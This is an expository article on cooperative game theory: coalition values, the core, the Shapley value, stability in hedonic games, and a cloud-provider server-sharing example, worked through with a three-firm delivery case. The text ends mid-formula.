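# Pooling Resources Among Self-Interested Parties: Coalition Formation, Stability and the Incentive to Share

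## How game theory models parties that pool resources

Cooperative game theory studies how much self-interested parties can earn by acting together, which groups they form, and how they can divide the proceeds so that none of them would do better elsewhere. The parties may be firms, hospitals, power companies or people with a spare computer. Each owns something that is worth more when combined with what the others own. But each cares only about its own share, so a plan that would make the whole group richer can still fail.

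### Where the gain comes from, and how parties defect

Spare capacity is the most obvious source of gain from pooling. A delivery firm that owns enough trucks for its busiest day leaves many parked on other days, and a neighbouring firm that is busiest at another time could use them.

Pooling can also increase output through scale. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) models a cornfield split into small plots whose owners also supply labour. A group that holds a fraction c/C of the land and has l workers harvests (c/C) × f(l), where f rises with the number of workers. If two owners merge their plots, the workers of both can work all of the land, so the joint harvest is at least as large as the two separate ones combined. Some resources are worthless until they are combined with a matching resource. In another of Shapley's models, some traders hold left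 gloves and others hold right gloves, and only a pair can be sold, for one dollar.

Sharing a reserve can reduce the total that firms need to hold. Suppose n firms each face a daily demand that varies around its mean with standard deviation σ, and each keeps a reserve of 2σ. Separately, they hold 2nσ in total. If their demands vary independently, the standard deviation of the total demand is only √n × σ, so a shared reserve of 2√n × σ gives the same margin of safety. Four firms then need half the reserve they needed separately, but they save nothing if their demands all peak on the same day.

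A bigger group does not necessarily earn more. Game theorists call a situation superadditive when separate coalitions never lose by merging, but this assumption can fail. Aumann and Dreze (1974), in *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures*, give the example of two independent farmers who merge and share the proceeds. Each may then work less carefully, and their output can fall below what they produced separately, despite a better division of labour. Coordination also costs money, and competition law forbids some mergers.

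The slacking farmers are also an example of defection, meaning any self-interested departure from the joint plan. The main forms are these:

- Leaving: a party goes back to working alone, or several members walk out together and set up their own pool.
- Switching: a party moves to another existing coalition that pays it better.
- Withholding: a party stays and draws its share, but keeps back some of its resources or effort.
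- Misreporting: a party gives false figures for what it owns, needs or could earn elsewhere, because its share depends on them.
- Sabotage: a party damages the joint work, perhaps because it also has a stake in a competitor.

Leaving and switching are choices about which coalition to belong to, and the stability concepts below deal with them directly. The other forms occur without changing a coalition's membership, so a model of them must also include each party's choice of how much to contribute and what to report.

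### Three firms and their coalition values

Take three invented delivery firms. A and B are equally large and have their busy days at different times; C is small. A coalition is a group of parties that pool resources and act together, and it may have one member or include everyone, in which case it is the grand coalition. The coalition value, written v(S) for a coalition S, is the total benefit that S can produce by itself. For the three firms, in millions a year:

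| Coalition | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 14 |

A party's outside option is what it gets by working alone, which is 4 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C.

What a coalition can get "by itself" depends on an assumption about what the others do. Shapley defines v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the others do, and warns that this is too pessimistic when the worst threats against the coalition would also hurt those who carry them out. Giving each coalition a single value also assumes that C earns 1 alone whether or not A and B have merged. If a merged AB would take customers from C, we need a more complicated model in which a coalition's value depends on how everyone else is grouped. Aumann and Dreze mention such models but leave them aside as technically difficult.

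A partition divides all parties into separate coalitions, with each party in exactly one. Three firms have five possible partitions. If each firm stays alone, they earn 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 in total. Pairing C with either of the large firms brings the total to 10, pairing A with B brings it to 13, and the grand coalition earns 14. The grand coalition is therefore the system optimum, the arrangement with the highest total benefit, regardless of who receives it. Once A and B are together, adding C raises the total by only 1.

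### Dividing the value

A division rule splits a coalition's value among its members. The simplest is the equal split, which gives each firm 14/3, or about 4.67, in the grand coalition. That division is individually rational because each firm receives at least its outside option. An equal split between A and C would not be individually rational, since A would receive 3 but can earn 4 alone.

Individual rationality only ensures that no party earns less than it would alone. Under the equal split, A and B together receive 9.33, but they could earn 12 as a pair. If they left and split that equally, each would get 6.

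The core is the set of ways to divide the grand coalition's value so that no group could earn more by leaving together. The payments must add up to v(ABC), and for every coalition S the payments to its members must add up to at least v(S). In the three-firm example, A and B must receive at least 12 between them, so C can have at most 2, and C will not accept less than 1. B and C must receive at least 6 between them, so A can have at most 8, and the same limit holds for B. Every division of the 14 within these bounds is in the core, for instance (6, 6, 2) or (8, 5, 1), with payments in the order A, B, C. The core therefore leaves the firms much to bargain over, and in some games it is empty.

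The Shapley value, by contrast, always gives a single answer. It pays each party its average added value over all orders in which the members could have joined. For n parties, the payment to party i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S have arrived before i when all orders are equally likely.

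Three firms can join in only six orders, so counting directly is quicker than using the formula. A adds 4 in each of the two orders in which it comes first. It adds 8 when it comes second after B (12 − 4), 5 when it comes second after C (6 − 1), and 8 in each of the two orders in which it comes last (14 − 6). Its average is (4 + 4 + 8 + 5 + 8 + 8)/6, or 6.17. B's average is also 6.17. C adds 1 when it comes first and 2 in every other position, which averages 1.67.

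These payments, (6.17, 6.17, 1.67), lie in the core. A and B now receive 12.33 together, more than the 12 they could earn as a pair. The firms, their trucks and the total of 14 are unchanged, but under the new division no group can earn more by leaving the system optimum. C's payment falls from 4.67 to 1.67, which is still more than it would earn alone.

The case for the Shapley value rests on a uniqueness result. It is the only rule under which the members share out the whole value, interchangeable parties receive the same, a party that never adds anything receives nothing, and the payments from two separate games add up when the games are combined. The rule also credits different kinds of resource in a sensible way. In Shapley's cornfield with many small owners, each owner's fraction of the harvest comes to roughly

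A × (fraction of the land) + (1 − A) × (fraction of the labour)

where A is here a number between 0 and 1: the area under the production curve f, as a fraction of the rectangle that encloses it. If f is a straight line, land and labour count equally. If a few workers already bring in most of the crop, A is close to 1 and an owner's share depends mainly on land.

The axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value do not require that every group receive at least as much as it could earn by leaving, so the Shapley value can fall outside the core. Suppose one person holds a left glove, two others each hold a right glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. The Shapley value gives the holder of the left glove 2/3 of a dollar and each of the others 1/6. The holder of the left glove and either holder of a right glove therefore receive 5/6 of a dollar between them, but could earn a dollar by leaving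 together. The only division in the core gives the whole dollar to the holder of the left glove. Whether that is fair to the holders of right gloves is a separate question, but the Shapley value gives them some credit for their bargaining power.

A party can also gain under this rule by overstating what it could earn alone. Suppose A persuades B and C that it could earn 5 alone, when it could really earn only 4. Its added value rises by 1 in the two orders where it comes first, so its payment rises by 1/3, to 6.5. The pool's total earnings don't change, so B and C each lose 1/6.

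When the firms do not all join together, Aumann and Dreze assume that each coalition divides exactly its own value among its members. They prove that the Shapley value can then be calculated separately for each coalition. If A and B join and C stays out, A and B receive 6 each and C keeps its 1.

### Choosing a coalition

Once the parties know the division rule, each can work out what it would get in every coalition it might join, then choose one. This makes the situation a hedonic game, a model in which each party cares only about who is in its own coalition, so its preferences "completely ignore inter-coalitional dependencies" (Aziz and Savani, 2016, *Hedonic games*). Under equal splits, A likes AB best (a share of 6), then ABC (4.67), then working alone (4), and AC least (3). B's ranking is the same with A and B swapped. C likes ABC best (4.67), then a pair with either large firm (3),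 then working alone (1).

A partition is Nash-stable if no single party would gain by going alone or moving to another existing coalition, assuming coalitions can't refuse new members. The grand coalition passes this test under equal splits because there is no other coalition to join, and working alone pays each firm less than 4.67. The partition with A and B together and C apart fails because C would raise its payoff from 1 to 4.67 by joining them.

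However, A and B would each fall from 6 to 4.67 if C joined. Individual stability differs from Nash stability only in that a coalition may refuse a newcomer who would harm any of its members. A and B would refuse C, and neither wants to leave, so their partition is individually stable.

In a hedonic game, a group can also block a partition if all its members would be better off forming a coalition by themselves. A partition that no group blocks is core-stable. This applies the idea of the core to partitions, with the division rule held fixed. The table lists all five partitions under equal splits.

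| Partition | Total | Payments to A, B, C | Nash-stable | Individually stable | Core-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 14 | 4.67, 4.67, 4.67 | yes | yes | no: A and B leave |
| AB and C | 13 | 6, 6, 1 | no: C joins | yes | yes |
| AC and B | 10 | 3, 4, 3 | no | no | no |
| BC and A | 10 | 4, 3, 3 | no | no | no |
| A, B and C apart | 9 | 4, 4, 1 | no | no | no |

Every Nash-stable partition is also individually stable, since a right to refuse newcomers can only rule out moves. But Suksompong (2018), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, points out that neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. In the three-firm example, the grand coalition is Nash stable but not core stable, because no firm gains by leaving alone but two firms gain by leaving together. The partition of AB and C is core stable, but it is not Nash stable because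 C would join A and B if they could not refuse. Calling a partition stable therefore means little without specifying who can move together and who can refuse a move. In a real pool, this depends on the admission rules and on whether members can talk to each other privately.

The price of anarchy measures the loss from self-interest as the ratio of the system optimum to the worst stable outcome. It also depends on the kind of stability. If nobody can refuse entry, the only stable partition of the three firms is the grand coalition, and the ratio is 14/14 = 1. If coalitions can refuse entry, the worst stable total is 13 and the ratio is 14/13, about 1.08. In this example, the right to turn C away costs the group 1 million a year. Other games have far larger ratios, and some have no stable partition.

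If every coalition instead divides its value by the Shapley value, A gets 6.17 in the grand coalition, 6 with B, 4.5 with C and 4 alone. C gets 1.67 with both large firms, 1.5 with one and 1 alone. All three firms now prefer the grand coalition. A and B would each gain 0.17 by admitting C, so they no longer refuse, and the grand coalition is the only partition that is stable in any of the three senses.

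### Binding contracts and money

So far we have assumed that the firms keep their agreements and pay each other in money. In real pools, one or the other assumption often fails.

According to the glossary of the encyclopedia entry *Cooperative Games* (2017), forming a coalition presupposes binding agreements by definition. If A, B and C sign a contract, a court can make each of them supply its trucks and pay out the agreed shares. The threat to leave then matters only while they negotiate or renew the contract. Without an enforceable contract, each party must still gain from keeping its promise when the time comes to act. Suppose one more truck would add 0.3 to the grand coalition's earnings and cost its owner 0.2. The group would gain 0.1, but under an equal split the owner would receive only a third of the 0.3, which is less than the truck's cost, and so would not supply it. A contract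 helps only if the others can see that the truck was available.

Contracts can also keep a party in a coalition when it would do better elsewhere. Suksompong describes a weaker form of stability in which a party needs the consent of both the members it leaves and those it joins. If A had agreed to an equal split with C, A would receive 3, less than its outside option of 4. C could forbid A to leave, because C's payoff would drop from 3 to 1.

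The assumption about money is that members can transfer value freely and measure it on the same scale. In the partition where A and B keep C out under equal splits, money would let C offer to join for 1.5 million and leave 12.5 million to the other two, so all three firms would gain. If the equal split is fixed and no side payment is possible, C has nothing to offer, and the firms do not earn the extra million. Organisations that share a resource in kind are in this situation, because each benefits only from the use it gets.

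The concepts still apply, in altered form, to games in which the parties cannot pay each other. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, extended the core to such games, where a group leaves only if it can reach an outcome that its members prefer. Shapley describes a generalised value that relies on hypothetical exchange rates between the parties' benefits, chosen so that no actual transfer is necessary. It is harder to get every party to share the goal of a system optimum without payments, because those who gain from it cannot compensate those who lose.

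Even contracts and money together do not guarantee the best outcome. Aumann and Dreze give an example, credited to the game theorist Michael Maschler, in which three identical players earn nothing alone, 8 as a pair and 9 as a trio. Two of them meet for lunch without the third and can agree on the spot to take 4 each. If they invite the third player, the likely result is 3 each. They could offer the newcomer just ½ and divide the remaining 8½, but the third player could then make a rival offer to either of them, and neither wants to run that risk. So the pair closes the deal, and the players earn 8 in total instead of 9. The core is empty here because giving every pair at least 8 would require a total of at least 12, and the trio earns only 9. The delivery firms avoid this problem because C has so little to offer A or B as a partner.

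### Where the concepts come from

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, and it became a central solution concept of the field, according to Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008). The core is about as old. Aumann reports that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, used it before Donald Gillies first defined it explicitly. Most of this early work assumed that all the parties would form a single coalition, called the grand coalition. In 1974 Aumann and Dreze showed how to apply the core, the Shapley value and several related concepts to any given partition of the parties into coalitions.

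Their discussion also includes an early form of the idea behind hedonic games. They observe that professors in a small country could earn more abroad but stay because they prefer to live at home, though they may well cite foreign salaries when they negotiate their own. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, built such preferences into a model in which a person's benefit depends both on what they consume and on which coalition they belong to. They were surprised to find that payments between coalitions may be necessary to reach an outcome in which nobody can be made better off without harming somebody else. They also introduced two concepts of individual stability. Bullinger notes in a later paper that hedonic games then received little attention for two decades, until several papers revived the idea around 2000. One of them was Bogomolnaia and Jackson's *The Stability of Hedonic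 Coalition Structures* (2002), which Suksompong credits with the definitions of Nash and individual stability given here.

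## When a stable partition exists, and how good it is

A Nash-stable partition may not exist, even with only two parties. Suppose X wants to work with Y, while Y prefers to work alone. If they are apart, X joins Y, and if they are together, Y leaves. No other partition is possible.

Under equal splits, firms A and C would be in this position if B did not exist, since C would gain from the partnership and A would lose. If A can refuse entry, the two stay apart. That partition is individually stable, though the firms earn 5 in total instead of the 6 they would earn together.

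A right of refusal doesn't guarantee a stable partition. Suppose three parties, X, Y and Z, can work in pairs but not as a trio, and get nothing alone. X gets 2 from working with Y and 1 from working with Z. Y gets 2 with Z and 1 with X, and Z gets 2 with X and 1 with Y. If X and Y are together, Y leaves for Z. Z then leaves Y for X, X leaves Z for Y, and the cycle starts again. Nobody refuses, because each newcomer joins a party that would otherwise be alone and get nothing.

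The usual way to rule out such cycles is to find a potential function, which assigns each partition a number that rises whenever one party makes a move that benefits itself. There are finitely many partitions, so the number cannot rise forever, and the moves must stop at a partition where no party can gain by moving. Augustine, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games*, credit Monderer and Shapley with introducing games that have such a function, called potential games, in 1996. Pools have a potential function under at least two conditions, one on the parties' preferences and one on the division rule.

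### Pairs whose members benefit equally

Suppose each pair of parties i and j has a value w(i,j), positive or negative, that both receive when they are in the same coalition. A party's benefit is the sum of its pair values with the other members of its coalition. Such a game is called additively separable because benefits are sums of pair values, and symmetric because both members of each pair receive the same value.

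Let W be the sum of w(i,j) over all pairs that share a coalition. When party i moves from coalition S to coalition T, the only pairs affected are those that include i, so

change in W = [sum of w(i,j) over the members j of T] − [sum of w(i,j) over the other members j of S]

The first bracket is i's benefit after the move and the second is its benefit before, so W rises by exactly what i gains. This makes W a potential function, which is how Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed that every symmetric game of this kind has a Nash-stable partition. The parties reach one wherever they start and in whatever order they move. If coalitions can refuse newcomers, fewer moves are possible, but each one still raises W, so the process still ends.

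The argument also shows that the system optimum is stable. Each pair value counts twice in the total benefit, once for each member, so the total is 2W and the optimum maximizes W. Any move that benefited the moving party would raise W, so no party can gain by moving from the optimum.

Symmetry is a strong assumption. X and Y violate it, since X likes Y's company but Y dislikes X's. Payments can sometimes create symmetry. If X gains 3 from the partnership and Y loses 1, X can pay Y 2, leaving each 1 better off. Pagano and Schlenga (2026) note in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that replacing a pair's two values with their average doesn't change the total benefit of a partition. So if every pair could make such payments, the original optimum would become stable. But each party would have to know how much its partners gain, and X has a reason to understate its gain.

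### Dividing the value by Shapley's rule

When coalitions divide money among their members, the existence of a stable partition can depend on the division rule. *On the Nash Stability in the Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2014) examines which rules lead to a Nash-stable partition. For two parties, it is enough to split the gain from joining equally, which is the same division the Shapley value gives. A and C gain 1 by working together, so each would receive 0.5 more than it would alone. Their shares would be 4.5 and 1.5, and both would want to join.

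The result carries over to any number of parties because of a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell (1989), in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*. They looked for a function P that assigns one number to each coalition, with P = 0 for the empty one, such that the differences

P(S) − P(S without i)

add up to v(S) when summed over the members i of S. They proved that exactly one such function exists, and that each difference is the Shapley payment to i. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, rearranges the condition into a recipe for calculating P, starting with the smallest coalitions:

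P(S) = [ v(S) + Σ P(S without i) ] / |S|

For a single firm, P is the firm's own value, which is 4 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. For the pairs, P(AB) = (12 + 4 + 4)/2 = 10, and P(AC) = P(BC) = (6 + 4 + 1)/2 = 5.5. For all three, P(ABC) = (14 + 10 + 5.5 + 5.5)/3 = 11.67. A's payment in the grand coalition is P(ABC) − P(BC) = 11.67 − 5.5 = 6.17, the same as the average over all orders of joining.

Now add up P over all the coalitions in a partition. If party i moves from S to T, the sum changes by

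[ P(T with i) − P(T) ] − [ P(S) − P(S without i) ]

This is i's new payment minus its old one. Every selfish move therefore raises the sum of P by exactly the mover's gain, so the moves must end in a Nash-stable partition. This holds for any coalition values, even if pooling destroys value.

| Partition | Total value | Sum of P |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C apart | 9 | 9 |
| AC and B | 10 | 9.5 |
| BC and A | 10 | 9.5 |
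| AB and C | 13 | 11 |
| ABC | 14 | 11.67 |

When C joins A and B, for example, its payment rises from 1 to 1.67 and the sum rises from 11 to 11.67.

According to *Random partitions, potential of the Shapley value, and games with externalities*, P is the expected total value of a random partition. In the three-firm example, A arrives first. B then works alone or joins A, with equal probability. C works alone, joins A or joins B, each with probability 1/3. The grand coalition therefore forms with probability 1/3, and each of the other four partitions with probability 1/6. The expected total is (9 + 10 + 10 + 13 + 2 × 14)/6 = 11.67, which matches P(ABC).

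Symmetric pair values are a special case. If v(S) is twice the sum of the pair values inside S, the Shapley value gives each party the sum of its own pair values, and P(S) is half of v(S). In *Nash-stable coalition partition and potential functions in games with coalition structure*, Gusev (2021) also uses a potential function to prove that a stable partition exists, both for the Shapley value applied within each coalition and for a weighted value.

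Quite different division rules mostly cannot do as well in games where parties choose which resources to use and the users of each resource share the value it produces. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) show in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* that if a rule must pay out exactly the value produced and guarantee a stable outcome whatever resources exist and whatever choices each party has, only the Shapley value and its weighted generalisations qualify.

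Equal splitting does not meet this requirement in general, as A and C show, but it can in a particular game, as it did when B was present. It also works whenever a coalition's value depends only on how many members it has, because the equal split is then the Shapley value. A pool with known and fairly stable membership may therefore not need the Shapley value, but someone designing a rule for unknown future members has much less choice.

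### Stable partitions with very low benefits

A potential function guarantees that the parties stop moving, but they may stop somewhere terrible. Take four parties with symmetric pair values, where e is small and M is large:

| Pairs | Value to each member |
|---|---|
| 12 and 34 | e |
| 13 and 24 | M |
| 14 and 23 | −M |

Suppose party 1 is paired with 2, and 3 with 4. Each party gets e, so the total is 4e. If party 1 joined the other pair, it would gain M from 3 and lose M from 4, for a total of 0. It would also get 0 by working alone. The same is true of the other three parties, so the partition is Nash-stable. If 1 were paired with 3, and 2 with 4, each would get M and the total would be 4M. The price of anarchy is therefore at least M/e, and it has no upper bound because e can be arbitrarily small.

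The good partition is also stable, because it maximises W. The parties stay in the bad partition because each can join its good partner only by joining its enemy as well. If 1 and 3 could leave together, they would, and then 2 and 4 would also pair up. The starting point also matters, because if all four begin alone and each chooses its best available move, they reach the optimum directly.

If parties can move jointly and the requirement is core stability, a stable partition is no longer guaranteed to exist, even with symmetric pair values. The proof for single moves relies on the mover's gain being the whole change in W. When a group leaves together, its members can gain while the parties they leave behind lose more, so W can fall.

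Under the Shapley value, the system optimum may not be stable, because the moves raise the sum of P rather than the total value. Suppose adding C to A and B caused some congestion, so that the grand coalition earned 12.5 million instead of 14 million. The best partition would then be AB and C, which earns 13 million in total. C would add only 0.5 million by joining, less than the 1 million it earns alone. But the Shapley value averages what C adds over all orders of arrival, including those in which C arrives early and adds more, so C would receive (1 + 2 + 0.5)/3 = 1.17 million. If A and B can't refuse, C joins, and the grand coalition is the only Nash-stable partition. The firms together then earn half a million a year less than under AB and C.

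Paying each party i only what it adds to coalition S by joining last, v(S) − v(S without i), would correct this. C would be offered 0.5 and would stay out. As Gopalakrishnan and colleagues explain, the total value is a potential function under this rule, so the optimum is always stable. However, the payments may not add up to what the coalition earns. A and B would each be due 8 but earn only 12 together, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 4.

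### When the loss has a limit

Under some conditions, the Shapley value does limit the loss. Augustine and colleagues consider parties that each choose one of a fixed number of teams, as job seekers choose among companies. They assume that adding a member never lowers a team's value, but that a party adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one. They prove that the price of anarchy with n parties is at most 2 − 1/n.

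A slightly weaker bound of 2 takes a few steps to derive. Let Q be a stable partition and O the optimal one, and let Q(j) and O(j) be the members of team j in Q and O.

1. Take any party that O assigns to team j. In Q it could join that team, where the Shapley value would pay it at least what it adds as the last to arrive. It has no wish to move, so it must already be earning at least that much.
2. Add this up over everyone in O(j). Because of diminishing returns, their present earnings come to at least v(Q(j) and O(j) combined) − v(Q(j)), which is at least v(O(j)) − v(Q(j)).
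3. Add this up over all teams. Everyone's earnings together equal the total value of Q, so that total is at least the optimum minus the total value of Q. The optimum is therefore at most twice the value of Q.

Larger games can come close to this bound. Augustine and colleagues construct examples with n parties in which the worst stable outcome falls short of the optimum by a factor of 2 − 2/(n + 1). Even the best stable outcome falls short by a factor of 2 − 4/(n + 1). With 19 parties, these factors are 1.9 and 1.8.

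The bound does not help much with a pool whose members gain from scale, because it assumes diminishing returns. If these hold from the first member onwards, two parties together earn no more than they would separately. Parties join teams in this model because they need a team to work in and the number of teams is limited. The three delivery firms violate the assumption, since A adds 4 alone but 8 when it joins B. The four-party example also violates it, and the loss there has no limit even with Shapley payments.

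Augustine and colleagues also study a seniority rule, which continues to pay each party at least what it added when it joined. If all parties start outside the teams and choose in turn, each moves only once, because later arrivals never make another team more attractive. With n parties, the process therefore ends after n moves, and the system optimum is stable even against moves by groups. But the rule can pay two identical parties very different amounts just because one arrived earlier.

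### How hard a stable partition is to find

Ten parties can be partitioned in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Trying every partition is impractical for a large pool, so it matters whether there is a faster method.

There is probably no fast general method for finding a stable partition in additively separable games without symmetry. *Computational complexity in additive hedonic games* (Sung and Dimitrov, 2008) proves that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete, as is deciding whether an individually stable one exists. A proposed partition is easy to check, but no known method always finds a stable one, or shows that there is none, in time polynomial in the number of parties. Both problems are NP-complete in the strong sense, so they remain hard even when the values that parties assign to one another are restricted to small numbers.

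Core stability is harder still. With thirty parties, even checking a proposed partition can require searching through over a billion groups that might leave.

When pair values are symmetric, a stable partition exists and the parties can reach it through selfish moves, but this may take a very long time. Gairing and Savani (2015), in *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games*, showed that finding a Nash-stable or individually stable partition is PLS-complete. This places it among the hardest problems in PLS, a class in which each improvement is easy to find but the number of improvements may be huge. Computer scientists believe that these hardest problems have no polynomial-time solution. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) extends the result to parties that can communicate only through one central party, so at most one coalition can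 have more than one member.

This may be less of an obstacle in practice, because the hard cases need pair values of very different sizes. If 50 parties have whole-number pair values between −10 and 10, there are 1,225 pairs, so W lies between −12,250 and 12,250. Each selfish move raises W by at least 1, so the process ends after at most 24,500 moves. A computer can easily handle that many, but it would be a lot of reorganisations for 50 companies.

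Exit rules have a surprisingly large effect on how quickly selfish moves lead to a stable partition. Gairing and Savani found that this takes polynomial time if any member can forbid another to leave, whether or not entry is free. When two parties with a positive pair value share a coalition, each will forbid the other to leave, so neither moves again. If every party always chooses its best available move, each moves at most twice, once to get away from bad partners and once to join a good one. But the rule can also hold a party in a coalition where its losses from other members outweigh its gain from that one partner, and then quick stability is not much of an advantage. A milder rule that requires majority consent in both the old and the new coalition also leads to stability in polynomial time.

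A right to refuse newcomers may matter more in typical cases than in the worst case. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work showing that, with high probability, games with random preferences have no Nash-stable partition but do have individually stable ones that are easy to compute. When parties divide the others only into friends and enemies, an individually stable partition always exists, but a Nash-stable one may not. *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2022) likewise finds a sharp boundary between Nash stability and the kinds of stability that require someone's consent.

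The system optimum is no easier to find, because maximising the total benefit is NP-hard, as Pagano and Schlenga report from earlier work. They study a different goal, the geometric mean of the parties' benefits, which favours partitions that leave nobody with very little. Maximising this is also NP-hard. So even though a symmetric game has a stable optimum, a coordinator may not be able to calculate it and tell everyone where to go.

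### Limits on the size and number of coalitions

Real pools often have a minimum or maximum size, and such limits can remove stable partitions. X, Y and Z from the beginning of this section cycle endlessly only because a pool can have at most two members. If they could form a trio and each received the sum of its pair values, everyone would get 3 and nobody would leave.

Bullinger and colleagues show that, under these size limits, a Nash-stable partition still exists when pair values are symmetric, as long as no party may leave a coalition that would then be too small. Without that restriction, a stable partition may not exist even under the weakest of the usual definitions, which lets a party move only if both its old and new coalitions consent.

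A small example shows why. Suppose a hub benefits from working with each of three suppliers, each supplier benefits equally from working with the hub, and the suppliers have no effect on each other. Coalitions must have two or three members, so the four parties have to form two pairs. One supplier is then paired with the hub, and the other two are paired with each other. Either of those two would gain by joining the hub's pair, the hub would gain too, and the supplier left behind would lose nothing. All three ways of forming two pairs have this problem.

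When there is only an upper limit and pair values need not be symmetric, deciding whether a Nash-stable or individually stable partition exists remains NP-complete. If moves need consent from both sides, an algorithm by Bullinger and colleagues finds a stable partition in polynomial time.

Limits can even make it hard to give every party at least its outside option. Without them this is trivial, because everyone can work alone. *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the parties must form exactly k coalitions. Deciding whether an individually rational partition exists is then NP-complete for every k of two or more, even with symmetric values.

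*Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (Schierreich and Schlotter, 2026) studies the same question for parties that regard each other as friends, enemies or neither. If parties care most about avoiding enemies, each accepts only a coalition that contains none of its enemies. With two coalitions, such a partition is easy to find or rule out by putting one party in the first coalition, its enemies in the second, their enemies in the first, and so on. With three coalitions, the problem becomes NP-complete. If parties care most about having friends, a single friend makes up for any number of enemies, and the problem is NP-complete even with two coalitions. More partitions are then acceptable, but placing one party no longer determines where its enemies must go. With these preferences, the problem is easy if no coalition may have more than two members, since it then reduces to matching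 parties in pairs.

### Moves by whole coalitions

So far only one party has moved at a time, but companies also merge. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation*, propose a process that alternates between splits and mergers. In each round, any party whose Shapley payment is negative must leave and work alone. If any remaining member would still have a negative payment, the coalition breaks up completely. Then pairs of coalitions merge, one pair at a time, as long as a merger raises the total value. Zhu and Han prove that if no party has a negative value alone, the process settles in finite time, either on a partition where no split or merger applies or in a cycle that leaves the total value unchanged.

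The final partition can depend on which merger happens first. In the version of the delivery example with congestion, A and B may merge first. Adding C would then lower the total from 13 to 12.5, so the process stops at the optimum. But if A and C merge first, adding B raises the total from 10 to 12.5. The firms then form the grand coalition, and none splits off because all three Shapley payments are positive.

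The rule for splitting is also very lenient. Suppose X and Y could earn 4 each alone but only 2 together. If they start as a coalition, the Shapley value gives each 1. Neither share is negative, so they stay together and earn a quarter of what they could earn apart. Zhu and Han chose this rule so that coordination costs alone would not break up a coalition. But a self-interested party compares its share with what it could earn alone, not with zero, so both X and Y would leave.

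## Cloud providers that share servers to save energy

A cloud provider rents out computing power from its data centres. Its customers run their software in virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer but uses only part of a physical server. An idle server still uses a lot of electricity, so a provider saves money by packing its virtual machines onto few servers and switching the others off. Several providers can save more by packing all their virtual machines together, since they can fill half-empty servers and choose the most efficient ones any of them owns.

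Guazzone, Anglano and Sereno (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Distributed Coalition Formation in Energy-Aware Cloud Federations*, modelled cloud providers that share servers to save energy, an arrangement the industry calls a cloud federation. In their model, a provider can defect by leaving its coalition or switching to another, and it goes wherever it earns most. Providers can pay each other, and each coalition divides its value among its members using the Shapley value.

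### What a coalition of providers is worth

In the model, a server that is switched on draws

idle power + f × (full power − idle power)

where f is the fraction of its processor in use. Each virtual machine takes up a known fraction of a server's processor and memory. For any coalition S, an optimisation program finds the cheapest way to place all the members' virtual machines on all their servers. The coalition value is then

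v(S) = (what customers pay for the virtual machines of S) − (lowest electricity cost of running them on the servers of S)

This is profit in a narrow sense, because it leaves out hardware, buildings and staff.

In a simple case, three providers each own 30 servers, whose type differs by provider, and each has ten large virtual machines to run. Pooling their servers cuts their combined electricity bill from $3.96 to $2.85 an hour, or 28%, because they run everything on provider 1's efficient servers and switch off the rest.

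The providers' interests conflict more when efficient servers are scarce. In another example, provider 1 owns 42 servers, each of which can run three medium-sized virtual machines on about 481 watts. Providers 2 and 3 own 41 larger servers each, which can run five on 1,118 watts. A virtual machine therefore needs about 160 watts at provider 1 and 224 at the others. Provider 1 has 65 virtual machines to run, and the other two have 61 each. The values and Shapley payments, in dollars an hour, are:

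| Coalition | Value | Shapley payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| 2 alone | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| 3 alone | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| 1 and 2 | 12.08 | 7.07, 5.01 |
| 1 and 3 | 12.08 | 7.07, 5.01 |
| 2 and 3 | 8.49 | 4.25, 4.25 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 16.27 | 7.31, 4.48, 4.48 |

Provider 1's servers have room for 126 virtual machines. It runs 65 of its own, which leaves 61 places, exactly enough for the machines of provider 2 or provider 3 but not both. Once providers 1 and 2 have joined, provider 3 adds only 4.19, barely more than the 4.15 it earns alone.

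Providers 2 and 3 can also save about 20 cents an hour without provider 1. Alone, each fills twelve servers and needs a thirteenth for one last virtual machine. Together, they can put both of these virtual machines on one server and switch the other off.

### An empty core and a stable grand coalition

No division of the 16.27 can satisfy every group, so the core is empty. Providers 1 and 2 must receive at least 12.08 between them, so provider 3 can have at most 4.19. By the same reasoning, provider 2 can have at most 4.19. Providers 2 and 3 can therefore have at most 8.38 together, but they could earn 8.49 as a pair.

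There is a general test for this, the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Imagine that each provider spends half of every hour with each of its two possible partners. Everyone is then busy for the full hour, and the three pairs earn half their values, (12.08 + 12.08 + 8.49)/2 = 16.325 in total. This is more than the grand coalition earns. The theorem considers all such part-time schedules, which give each coalition S a weight α(S) between 0 and 1 so that the weights of the coalitions containing any one party add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if

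Σ α(S) × v(S) ≤ v(grand coalition)

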